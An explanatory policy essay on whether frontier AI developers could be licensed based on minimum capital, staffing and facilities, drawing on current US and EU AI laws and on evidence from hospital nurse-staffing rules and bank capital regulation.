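# Organizational capacity requirements as conditions for developing frontier AI

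## What a capacity requirement is, and what AI law asks for now

An organizational capacity requirement is a rule about what an organization must have before it may carry on a risky activity, such as enough money, enough qualified people, or suitable premises. Such rules are old and common. Banks must hold capital, the part of their funding that belongs to the owners and absorbs losses first. Applicants for a nuclear license in the United States must generally show that they can pay to build and run the plant. Companies that issue the digital certificates that browsers use to identify websites must vet their staff and guard the rooms where they keep their cryptographic keys.

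A government could apply the same idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading American examples. Each would need a license to continue training such models, and to get one, it would have to open its accounts, staff records and buildings to a regulator. A separate rule would address whether a particular model is safe. Such licensing is mostly just an idea so far. No frontier AI law enacted by an American state sets a minimum for a developer's money or headcount, and the European text that comes closest does not specify the amounts.

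### Three kinds of rule

A capacity requirement, sometimes called an input requirement, specifies what an organization must have. A process requirement specifies what it must do, such as assess risks or report incidents within three days. An outcome requirement specifies what results it must achieve, such as keeping harm below a ceiling or having a model pass a test.

Suppose a government fears that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It could require the developer to employ forty people qualified to test for that danger. It could instead require the developer to run a fixed set of tests before each release, or prohibit the release of any model that fails them. To check compliance, an inspector would examine payroll and résumés for the staffing rule, test records for the testing rule, and the model's scores for the prohibition.

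A developer can comply with one of these rules and still fail to meet the others. It can employ forty testers but give them only two days to work. If the law requires only testing, a developer can test a model carefully, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. A model can also pass its tests because the tests were inadequate.

Actual provisions often mix the kinds. For example, a duty to appoint a safety officer with the power to stop a release covers both a person the company must have and how it makes decisions. A rough way to sort such cases is to ask whether an inspector could verify compliance on a day when the company wasn't training or releasing anything. The inspector could check capital and payroll that day, but not compliance with a testing duty, since testing requires a model and someone working on it.

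### What a license adds

Most legal duties are enforced after the fact. A company needs no permission to begin, and it may pay a penalty if the government discovers and proves a breach. A license, by contrast, is permission that a company must hold before it starts and that a regulator can suspend or withdraw. The applicant bears the burden of proof, so the activity doesn't begin if the evidence is missing. The regulator also has leverage for as long as the activity continues, because losing permission to train the next model would hurt a frontier developer far more than most fines. The drawbacks are that licensing causes delay and gives officials a good deal of discretion.

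Registration resembles licensing in that a company must file a form and pay a fee before it may start, but the registrar has no grounds to refuse a complete form. This distinction is important for American AI law, which has several registration duties.

Licensing a developer is also different from approving a model. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies airlines as operators and separately certifies aircraft designs. In AI, a regulator could license a developer before any training begins and renew the license periodically, while each new model would need its own approval. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) identified three stages at which a license could apply: assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, OpenAI would need one to train a model there, and OpenAI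 would apply again before offering the finished model to customers. Smith argued that regulating only deployment would miss dangers that arise earlier, such as the theft of a model from a poorly secured cluster.

Capacity requirements fit most naturally in a license for the developer or the data center, because an official can assess the applicant's capacity before a model exists.

### Why capacity appeals to regulators

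Capacity requirements appeal partly because the alternatives are hard to write for frontier AI. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the New York law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A rule that punishes such events comes too late for the victims, and because the events are rare, it gives the regulator almost no cases to learn from. The company may also be unable to pay the damages. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and damages beyond its means do little to deter it.

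Tests of the model are supposed to fill the gap. In January 2024 Smith described the science of AI evaluation as still in its infancy and noted that leading developers were discovering new capabilities and safety problems in their models after release. Evaluators have much more practice now, but politicians have yet to agree on who should do the evaluating. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that this was the main dispute in the Senate's September 2026 negotiations over an AI bill.

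A regulator can check a developer's money and staff before the first training run. Even one who cannot judge a neural network can read a balance sheet, visit a building and interview a head of security. This is an advantage for an agency with too few technical staff, and Smith's article gives reason to expect such a shortage, since machine learning expertise was mainly in industry and universities.

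Minimums for staff or capital are easy to check, but they may have little to do with safety. A company can give forty people the title of safety researcher and set them to work on products. The developers whose models are most dangerous also tend to be rich and well staffed, so a modest minimum would change nothing at those companies and might stop a smaller one. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey prefers mandated transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That argument applies to a fixed headcount, which would be outdated as soon as software took over part of the testing. It probably applies less to a capital requirement.

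### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

Licensing was a mainstream proposal three years ago, though its advocates rarely had capacity in mind. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. The standards it proposed were processes: risk assessment before deployment, outside scrutiny of the model, and monitoring afterwards. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models. Developers would have had to maintain programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. Such standing programs could be called a kind of capacity, but the senators did not specify budgets or staff numbers for them.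 In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill under which a new federal agency would have issued permits for the most advanced systems.

Smith's list of conditions included a clear capacity requirement. Developers would train frontier models only in secure facilities and on secure hardware, which a company either has or lacks. The list also included processes, such as controls on access to the model, programs against insider threats, and regular evaluations during training. As an outcome condition, a developer would have to demonstrate that its model behaved safely before getting a license to deploy it. Smith set no minimum for a developer's finances or staff, but insisted that the regulator have in-house specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity, and enough money and computing power to run its own experiments.

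None of these proposals became law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts how the federal government came to oppose state regulation of frontier AI and how international meetings turned from safety toward investment and adoption. According to the paper, a more modest consensus is emerging that developers should write, publish and carry out safety frameworks.

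### What binds developers now

The European Union has the provision closest to a capacity requirement. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to show that they comply. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories assign responsibility for severe risks to particular people and bodies in the company and give them staff, money, information and computing power appropriate to the task. Separate provisions cover the qualifications of evaluation teams.

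Assigning responsibility is a process. The resources are capacity in the full sense, but the Code contains no figure for them. A supervisor who thought a safety team was too small would have to argue that its resources were not "appropriate", and the company could reply that they were. It is unclear which side would prevail.

Three American states have frontier AI laws, but only California's is in effect. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers, according to a summary by Center Forward (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety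 Law*, 2026). Its disclosure and whistleblower provisions take effect in January 2027, and its requirements to publish a framework and undergo an audit take effect in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The central requirement of all three laws is that a large developer publish a frontier AI framework, a written account of how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. Wiley Rein notes that New York took its wording from California, and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has much the same contents. The framework must cover thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce the danger, outside assessments, incident response and internal governance, which are all process requirements. It must also cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights,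 the learned numbers that make up a model. The developer chooses the level of protection and only has to describe its practices and follow them, so this is also a process requirement rather than a rule about facilities.

A capacity requirement could still arise in one way, through a developer's own framework. In New York, a large developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. A developer whose framework promised a safety team of a certain size would therefore break the law if the team fell below that size. The Illinois text creates a similar duty. But the developer writes the framework, and a careful company lawyer would keep such a number out of it. In Illinois, the developer can also revise the promise by publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days.

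Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including how it has designated and empowered the senior people responsible for the framework. No other enacted state provision addresses a developer's organization so directly, but the text sets no required number, qualifications or budget for those people. It does impose a capacity requirement on the auditor, which must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

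New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to pay a share of the administrative cost, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement covers the company's names, its addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone with a stake of 5% or more. A regulator could use that information for a fit-and-proper test, the check that financial supervisors make on the competence and integrity of the people in charge of a firm, but New York only registers the developer. The statement goes to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers and so knows how to examine a company's capital. The department's new AI office can write regulations to implement the law, but the additions that Wiley Rein describes are further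 reporting and publication duties, and a minimum for capital or staff would be hard to classify as either.

Outcome requirements have had no more success in the states. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments and signed the final law in March 2026. Wiley Rein's summary of that law does not mention such a ban.

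The federal government has begun deciding which models can be released, even though there is no licensing statute. An executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the public market. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. This account comes from the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Center is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also called the arrangement de facto licensing.

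These reviews are model approval in the terms used here. Officials decide on one model at a time, at release, and seem to judge what the model can do, so as far as outsiders can tell, this is an outcome requirement. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for the reviews in early August and declined to publish it. Officials may well ask about a developer's security or staffing before approving a model, but developers have no public standard to help them prepare for such questions.

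### What Congress is considering

The Senate's draft would put the power to block models into statute. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, described a bill under negotiation among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The duty of care governs how a developer works, and the blocking power is an outcome requirement. As reported, neither depends on the developer's organizational capacity. The bill's text had not appeared by mid-September.

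Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 with sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, 2026). Most of the bill follows the state laws, requiring a published framework, an annual audit, transparency reports, and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours.

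The bill also has a requirement like New York's. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without paying a fee and having a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. The statement would identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people. The bill would not let the Department reject a developer for lacking money or staff. The specific penalty for going ahead without a statement would be $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. By the bill's definition, large developers have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, which would probably deter them more than the fine.

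The bill does contain an outcome standard. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk far enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That part of the bill penalizes developers for refusing the assessment, blocking access, failing to report or misleading the government, but it sets no fine for falling short of the standard itself. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. At a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported it, whereas a licensing system would put the burden of proof on the developer.

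Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would license verifiers but only require developers to register. A verifier would apply by submitting a plan of its methods and its staff's technical qualifications, and by disclosing its sources of funding. The Commerce Department could grant the license only if it found that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. It would have to revoke the license if the verifier lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or used obsolete methods. It would also have to do so if models the verifier had passed fell short, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. These terms are a fairly complete model of how to write capacity, process and outcome conditions into one license.

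The bill would make its emergency procedure the only lawful way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not repeat June's export controls on that ground. The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, including any requirement to obtain certification, registration or other approval as a condition of developing a model, where the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. A state law that licensed developers based on their finances and staffing would very likely be void.

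The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Members of the next Congress have shown a desire for stricter rules, according to *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute. The administration, which says it prefers light regulation, could veto anything they pass. A license that required minimum capital and staffing would be more burdensome than anything currently proposed in either chamber.

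## Deciding what a requirement is for, and how to test whether it predicts safe conduct

Anyone who proposes a license to develop frontier AI has to explain what a minimum for money, staff or buildings would accomplish. It could keep careless companies out, give owners something to lose, make safe work possible, or pay for harm and an orderly shutdown. One requirement can serve several of these purposes and succeed at one while failing at another, so each purpose needs its own evidence.

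### Four jobs

A requirement that screens applicants leaves the regulator with a more careful group of license holders, because careless companies fail it or never apply. It works if careful companies can meet it more easily than careless ones, even if meeting it makes no company safer. The test is whether applicants who met the requirement went on to have fewer serious failures than those who missed it.

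Owners who will lose their own money in a disaster have a reason to restrain their managers. A researcher could test this incentive by checking whether companies' behavior changed when the owners' stake grew or shrank. The stake has to be large relative to the gains from recklessness. A forfeitable deposit of $10 million would hardly affect a developer that had spent $1 billion on AI, the level at which Obernolte's FRONTIER Act classifies a developer as large.

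Other requirements make safe work possible. A company can't test a model for biological dangers if nobody there knows biology. These requirements should be judged by what happens when a regulator forces companies to acquire the people or equipment they lack. A careless company can hire biologists about as easily as a careful one, so a rule that helps companies work safely may be useless for screening out careless ones.

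Money can also compensate victims, or pay for a shutdown in which a failing developer keeps its model weights under guard until someone else takes charge of them. A fund set aside for these purposes can succeed without preventing any accidents, so it should be judged by whether the money would still be there after a disaster, whether it would be enough, and how quickly people could get it.

An insurance rule for Texas oil and gas drillers seems to have done at least two of these jobs. Many small drillers had been judgment-proof, and a 2001 law required drillers to buy private insurance for damages beyond their own assets. Insurers based premiums on each driller's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that environmental outcomes among small firms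 improved substantially under the rule. Small firms also produced less, and most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The improvement suggests that the rule strengthened the incentive to operate safely, and the shift in production suggests that it also screened out riskier firms. The two effects are hard to separate, because outcomes among small firms may have improved only because the worst of them left.

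Insurance screened drillers well because it cost more for those with bad records. A flat minimum capital requirement doesn't screen companies this way, because it costs careful and careless ones the same.

The regulator's skill also affects what purpose a requirement serves. *Crises and Capital Requirements in Banking* (Morrison and White, 2005) presents a theoretical model in which a regulator can screen banks before licensing them, audit them afterwards and set capital requirements. When the regulator has a strong reputation for screening, capital requirements combat moral hazard, the temptation to gamble when others will bear part of the loss. Otherwise, they substitute for screening. A new AI agency with few technical staff would be in the weaker position, relying on financial requirements to screen applicants.

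### Where capacity fits among kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives a widely applicable account of when to use which kind of rule. It classifies rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. Performance-based rules dictate results, so they are outcome requirements. Management-based rules are process requirements because they require a company to analyze its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, carry it out. Technology-based rules dictate equipment or steps, and are closer to capacity requirements when they cover equipment and to process requirements when they cover steps.

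Their choice among the three depends on what the government can easily find out. If it can measure results, it should generally regulate results. If companies resemble one another and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology. If it can do neither, the best remaining option may be to require companies to plan, since they know their own operations better than inspectors do. Their examples include food contamination and chemical accidents.

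Frontier AI also seems to belong in that last group. Catastrophes are too rare to serve as an ongoing measure of results, and the technology changes within months. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend management-based rules for AI generally. They think a uniform performance test could suit an AI-assisted braking system but would be much harder to apply to a model with countless uses. Their argument about rapid change applies fully to frontier AI, but their argument about the variety of AI products, from movie recommendations to cancer screening, is weaker for a handful of companies training similar models.

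Capacity has no stage of its own in this scheme, but a footnote by Coglianese and Lazer suggests where it could fit. They treat a regulator as able to measure results if it can project them accurately from inputs. In their example, a regulator can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into a process, without installing a detector. If a developer's capital or staffing predicted accidents that well, a capacity requirement could substitute for an outcome requirement at much lower cost. But chemistry determines how much carbon dioxide a fuel produces, and nothing comparable links the number of safety researchers to the number of accidents, so someone has to establish that relation by observation.

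Planning rules have problems too, because firms can write poor plans. In 1996 the U.S. Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to write and follow hazard plans. Coglianese and Lazer report that the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, including 42 with incomplete hazard analyses. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Even so, the department found 10 to 60% less *Salmonella* than before the rule, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that this before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out other causes.

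A license can carry any of these rules as a condition. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) calls licensing a traditional tool that can be considered a form of prescriptive regulation, and a fixed minimum for staff or capital would certainly be prescriptive. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticizes the European Union's AI Act because the same rule covers too much and too little, and a fixed minimum would be open to the same criticism. A minimum of forty safety researchers might be wasteful at a company with one modest model and far too low at a company that releases a powerful one every month.

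### What hospitals reveal about capacity and results

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. Much of their vocabulary comes from *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian 2005, first published in 1966), which separates structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting of care, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications and finances. Process is what doctors and nurses do, and outcome is what happens to the patient. These correspond closely to capacity, process and outcome requirements.

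Donabedian considered outcomes the ultimate test of quality but listed reasons to use them carefully. Much besides medical care affects them, some take decades to appear, and you can't tell from a bad result what went wrong. Evidence about process often comes from records, which can be badly wrong. At one hospital, the pathologist reported an abnormality in 60 to 65% of a set of tissue samples, but a re-examination found it in only 5 to 8%. Structure is more concrete and easier to inspect, but he wrote that its relationship to process or outcome "is often not well established."

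California provided a good test of the relationship between nurse staffing and patient outcomes. A 1999 state law led to a rule, in force from January 2004, that limited general medical and surgical wards to five patients per nurse. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) compared 294 hospitals before and after the rule. Some had to hire many nurses to comply, while others already had enough. The main outcome measured was "failure to rescue," the death rate among patients who develop a serious complication, such as pneumonia or sepsis, in the hospital.

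| Patients per nurse, 2000–2002 | Hospitals | Average patients per nurse, before → after | Failure to rescue, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 → 4.71 | 17.7% → 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 → 4.27 | 17.1% → 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 → 3.90 | 16.8% → 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 → 3.45 | 16.0% → 12.7% |

Before the law, hospitals with fewer patients per nurse had lower death rates, and one extra patient per nurse was associated with a death rate about 2% higher in relative terms. But the hospitals that cut their ratios most improved by 2.2 percentage points, while those that barely changed theirs improved by 3.3. Someone who had only the earlier correlation might well have recommended the law.

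The authors then used each hospital's distance from the required ratio in 2000 to predict how much its staffing would change, so their estimate relied on staffing changes the law forced rather than ones hospitals chose. They found no significant effect on failure to rescue. The estimate was very small but imprecise, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

One explanation is that hospitals with plenty of nurses also tend to have better equipment, training and management, which account for the better results. Another is that extra nurses help only when a hospital has these things too. Nursing unions had warned that hospitals might cut other staff and give their work to the nurses.

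In terms of the four jobs, the study means that nurse staffing could predict a hospital's results, at least weakly, but requiring hospitals to hire nurses did little to improve those results. A regulator could have used the staffing ratio as a modest screen in 2002. The correlation between staffing and results still held in 2005 and 2006, after the hospitals with the fewest nurses had hired more.

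Queensland, Australia, had better results after it imposed minimum nurse-to-patient ratios at selected hospitals in 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients. Two years later, the odds of death within 30 days had fallen by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and risen by 7% in the others, though the rise could have been due to chance. In Denmark, a parental leave program reduced nurse employment by 15% in hospitals and 10% in nursing homes. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2021) found large increases in readmissions of heart attack patients and in nursing-home deaths, but no evidence of more hospital deaths.

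More nurses probably save lives in some settings, and the California result doesn't prove that staffing rules fail. But it does make simple correlations hard to trust. If the effect of something as familiar as nurse staffing varies this much with the place and the outcome measured, applying findings from banks or reactors to AI developers requires a good argument that they are similar.

### The arithmetic of screening

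Suppose that 1,000 companies apply for a license and that 70% of them are careful. The requirement is one that 90% of the careful companies and 50% of the careless ones can meet. Of the 700 careful applicants, 630 pass. Of the 300 careless ones, 150 pass. That makes 780 license holders, of whom 630 are careful:

(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.63 / 0.78 ≈ 81%

The requirement has raised the careful share from 70% to 81%. It has also turned away 70 careful companies and licensed 150 careless ones.

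The improvement depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which here is 90 to 50. A stricter version that passed 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones would raise the careful share of license holders to about 90%, but the regulator would refuse 140 careful companies. If the two pass rates were equal, the careful share would stay at 70% however strict the requirement was.

A capital minimum for frontier developers could easily fail to distinguish careful applicants from careless ones, because all of them may be rich enough to pass. If 70% of applicants are careful and every applicant passes, 70% of license holders will be careful too. The minimum might still serve a different purpose, which is to ensure that there is money for victims. To screen out careless applicants, a regulator would have to set the minimum high enough that some realistic applicants would fail, and would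 need evidence that those applicants were more often careless and not just smaller.

The real number of frontier applicants will be closer to ten than to 1,000. With so few applicants, the percentages describe what to expect on average, and a single careless company that gets through could matter more than the average.

### Measuring prediction with AUC

The example has a single pass mark, but a measure such as capital or staff numbers could have many possible pass marks. Each produces a different mix of bad companies caught and good ones wrongly flagged. Statisticians plot these combinations as a curve and summarize it by the area under the curve (AUC).

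The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen company that later had a serious failure had been rated riskier than a randomly chosen company that didn't, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5, as would a requirement that everyone passes, and a perfect measure would score 1.0. The pass-or-fail requirement above scores 0.70 at telling careless applicants from careful ones. The careful company passes and the careless one fails in 45% of such pairs, and both get the same result in 50%, so the score is 0.45 plus half of 0.50.

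When failures are rare, even a test with a high AUC can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 companies in 1,000 will have a serious accident, and a test flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Its AUC is 0.80, but it flags 8 companies that will have an accident and 198 that won't, so about 96% of its alarms are false. That might be acceptable if a flag leads to a closer inspection, but probably not if it leads to a company being refused permission to develop frontier AI.

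The AUC measures ranking, not causation. Ranking California hospitals by nurse staffing would have had some predictive value before the state's staffing law, but hiring more nurses still made no detectable difference.

### Traps in reading the evidence

The most misleading data may come from license holders, because they all meet the minimum and can't be compared with companies that fall below it. Suppose developers with fewer than ten security staff suffer frequent thefts, but above forty, more staff make no difference. If the minimum is forty, a study of licensed developers will find no relation between security staff and thefts, and readers may wrongly conclude that the minimum is pointless. California's nurse staffing rule also narrowed the range of the data, reducing the gap between the groups with the most and the fewest patients per nurse from 3.6 patients to 1.3, though not enough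 to remove the correlation. Researchers can avoid this problem by using records from before the rule, from places without it, or from refused applicants who operated elsewhere.

Companies also choose their capacity for reasons connected to safety. Well-run companies may hire more safety staff and be safer for other reasons, which makes staffing look more useful than it is. Staffing can also look less useful than it is. Hospitals assign more nurses to their sickest patients, so wards with many nurses can have many deaths. Similarly, a developer may build its largest safety team around its most dangerous model. To correct for these biases, researchers can study a change that the companies didn't choose, such as a new law, and use a comparison group that it didn't affect. Massachusetts credited its toxic chemicals law with part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions, but Coglianese and Lazer point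 out that other New England states without comparable programs also had better-than-average declines.

Once a number becomes a legal minimum, companies have a reason to meet it as cheaply as possible. Inspections of paperwork are poor at detecting this. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, and on about half the visits the production line it had selected wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Donabedian mentions a better method, testing capacity in stressful or hypothetical situations. An AI regulator could simulate a theft of model weights and see whether the security team noticed.

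Better capacity can make a safety record look worse. In the California hospitals with the fewest patients per nurse, recorded bedsores increased while failure-to-rescue rates fell. Cook and colleagues suspected that nurses on well-run wards had become more attentive to diagnosing bedsores, and they dropped bedsores as a measure. Counts of AI incidents will have the same problem, because a developer with a large monitoring team will find and report incidents that a less watchful competitor misses.

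The hardest problem is that serious accidents are rare. If ten developers operate for five years without a catastrophe, that record of 50 company-years is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true risk of almost 6% per company per year. If a requirement halved the yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, a study would need about 2,300 company-years with the requirement and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten developers would take more than four centuries to accumulate that much data.

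With so few developers, a worthless measure can also appear to predict disasters. If one of ten developers has a disaster, a worthless measure has a one-in-ten chance of ranking that developer as the riskiest, which would give it a perfect AUC of 1.0. A researcher who tries ten worthless and unrelated measures will, on average, find one with a perfect score. Near misses and security tests provide more data than disasters, but the data helps only if near misses and test failures have the same causes as disasters and companies report them consistently.

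### A checklist for the evidence on any requirement

1. Which job is the requirement meant to do, and does the evidence concern that job? Accident rates don't show whether a compensation fund would pay.
2. How many realistic applicants would fail, and are they more often careless than those who would pass?
3. Do the data include companies below the minimum?
4. Did the companies choose their capacity, or did something outside their control change it? Is there a comparison group?
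5. How many failures does the finding rest on, and how wide is the margin of error?
6. Who recorded the failures, and would a better-staffed company have recorded more of them?
7. Could a company meet the requirement without changing how it works, and has anyone tested the capacity in use?
8. Does the industry studied resemble frontier AI in the respects that made the requirement work or fail?

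## The record in banking: capital, managers and risk officers

Ten AI developers would take centuries to produce enough data to test a licensing requirement properly, but the United States alone has more than 4,000 banks, and national banks' accounts go back to the Civil War. For most of that time, regulators have licensed banks based on their capital and managers. However, most studies examine whether the bank itself survived, while a license for frontier AI would mainly be meant to protect people outside the company.

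### What a new bank must show

The founders of an American bank need a charter from either the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, or a state regulator. Nearly all also need deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

The application starts with capital. The FDIC has long expected a new bank to keep its capital at or above 8% of its assets for its first three years. Founders who forecast assets of $300 million at the end of the third year will need $24 million of capital then. If they also expect to lose $4 million along the way, they have to raise about $28 million at the start.

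Applicants also submit a business plan with several years of projected accounts, explaining who will borrow from the bank and where its deposits will come from. Regulators commonly approve a bank on the condition that it consult them before making any major change to the plan, such as switching from lending to local shops to speculating in property.

Finally, the proposed directors and senior officers must pass a fit-and-proper test. They submit their employment histories, personal finances and fingerprints. Checking for convictions or past regulatory bans is fairly mechanical, but an examiner has to use judgment to decide whether an honest person with twenty years in retail banking can run this particular bank.

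Even after screening, new banks remain riskier than established ones. The FDIC reported in 2016 that about 13% of the roughly 1,000 banks founded between 2000 and 2008 had failed by late 2015, compared with about 5% of small established banks. The new banks were unlucky to open just before the worst banking crisis in decades. The figures also can't show how much the screening helped, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

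### How capital absorbs a loss

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, mostly loans. Depositors supplied 92 of the funding and the owners supplied 8. Then some borrowers default and the bank loses 5.

| | Assets | Owed to depositors | Capital | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 92 | 8 | 8% |
| After a loss of 5 | 95 | 92 | 3 | 3.2% |
| After a further loss of 4 | 91 | 92 | −1 | Insolvent |

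The bank owes its depositors the same amount as before, so the owners bear the whole loss. To restore its ratio to 8%, the bank would have to raise 5 from investors. If it loses another 4 instead, its assets no longer cover its debts, and the depositors or their insurer lose money. American regulators have to intervene well before that, as the ratio falls below set levels.

Capital also affects what owners want their managers to do. Suppose the managers can make a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing 10. Owners with capital of 8 would end up with either 18 or nothing, for an average of 9, slightly more than they started with. Owners with capital of 3 would end up with either 13 or nothing, for an average of 6.5, more than double what they started with. Owners with capital of 10 or more would bear the whole loss, so they would gain nothing on average.

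A plain capital ratio treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling restaurant alike. Regulators therefore also use a risk-weighted ratio, in which safer assets count for less. Under the standard American weights, Treasury bonds count at 0%, most home mortgages at 50% and ordinary business loans at 100%. A bank with 40 in Treasury bonds, 40 in mortgages and 20 in business loans has risk-weighted assets of 0 + 20 + 20 = 40. With capital of 8, its risk-weighted ratio is 20%. A bank with the same capital and 100 in business loans has a ratio of 8%.

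Under the international Basel standards, banks need common equity tier 1 capital (roughly, shareholders' money and retained profits) equal to at least 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. The weights mainly reflect the risk that borrowers won't repay. A Treasury bond carries very little of that risk, but its market price falls when interest rates rise.

### What predicts a bank's failure

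The most thorough evidence on bank failure comes from *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), which uses the accounts of American national banks from 1863 to 1941 and of all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. More than 5,000 of the roughly 37,000 banks failed.

For each year, they estimated each bank's chance of failing soon, using measures of its insolvency risk and its "noncore" funding. Noncore funding, such as wholesale borrowing, costs a bank more than ordinary deposits and is more sensitive to its troubles. They also used the bank's age, its recent growth and the state of the economy. The table gives the AUC for several versions of the model.

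| Information used | Predicting failure within | 1863–1934 | 1959–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency measure and age | 1 year | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Funding measure and age | 1 year | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| All of the measures | 1 year | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| All of the measures | 5 years | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The one-year scores barely drop when the model predicts failures using only data from earlier years, so hindsight doesn't explain them. Banks in the worst 5% on both insolvency and funding had a 27% chance of failing within three years in both the older and the modern data. The average bank's chance was 2.5% in the older period and 1% in the modern one.

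Even this model would produce many false alarms. Correia and colleagues report that a forecaster willing to flag 10% of healthy modern banks would catch 92% of those about to fail. About 34 banks in 10,000 failed in a given year, so for every 10,000 banks, the forecaster would catch about 31 of the failures and wrongly flag about 1,000 healthy banks.

In the modern data, the insolvency measure behind these scores is net income divided by assets, which measures profit rather than capital. In the older data, it is retained profits as a share of the owners' funds, which partly reflects capital. The scores alone therefore do not vindicate capital requirements. In the parts of the older period with more detailed accounts, however, banks with a lower capital ratio (equity relative to assets) failed more often. Among modern banks that failed, the ratio fell by 8 percentage points in the run-up to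 failure, but much of that decline came from losses the banks were already suffering, so a low ratio just before failure is partly a symptom of those losses.

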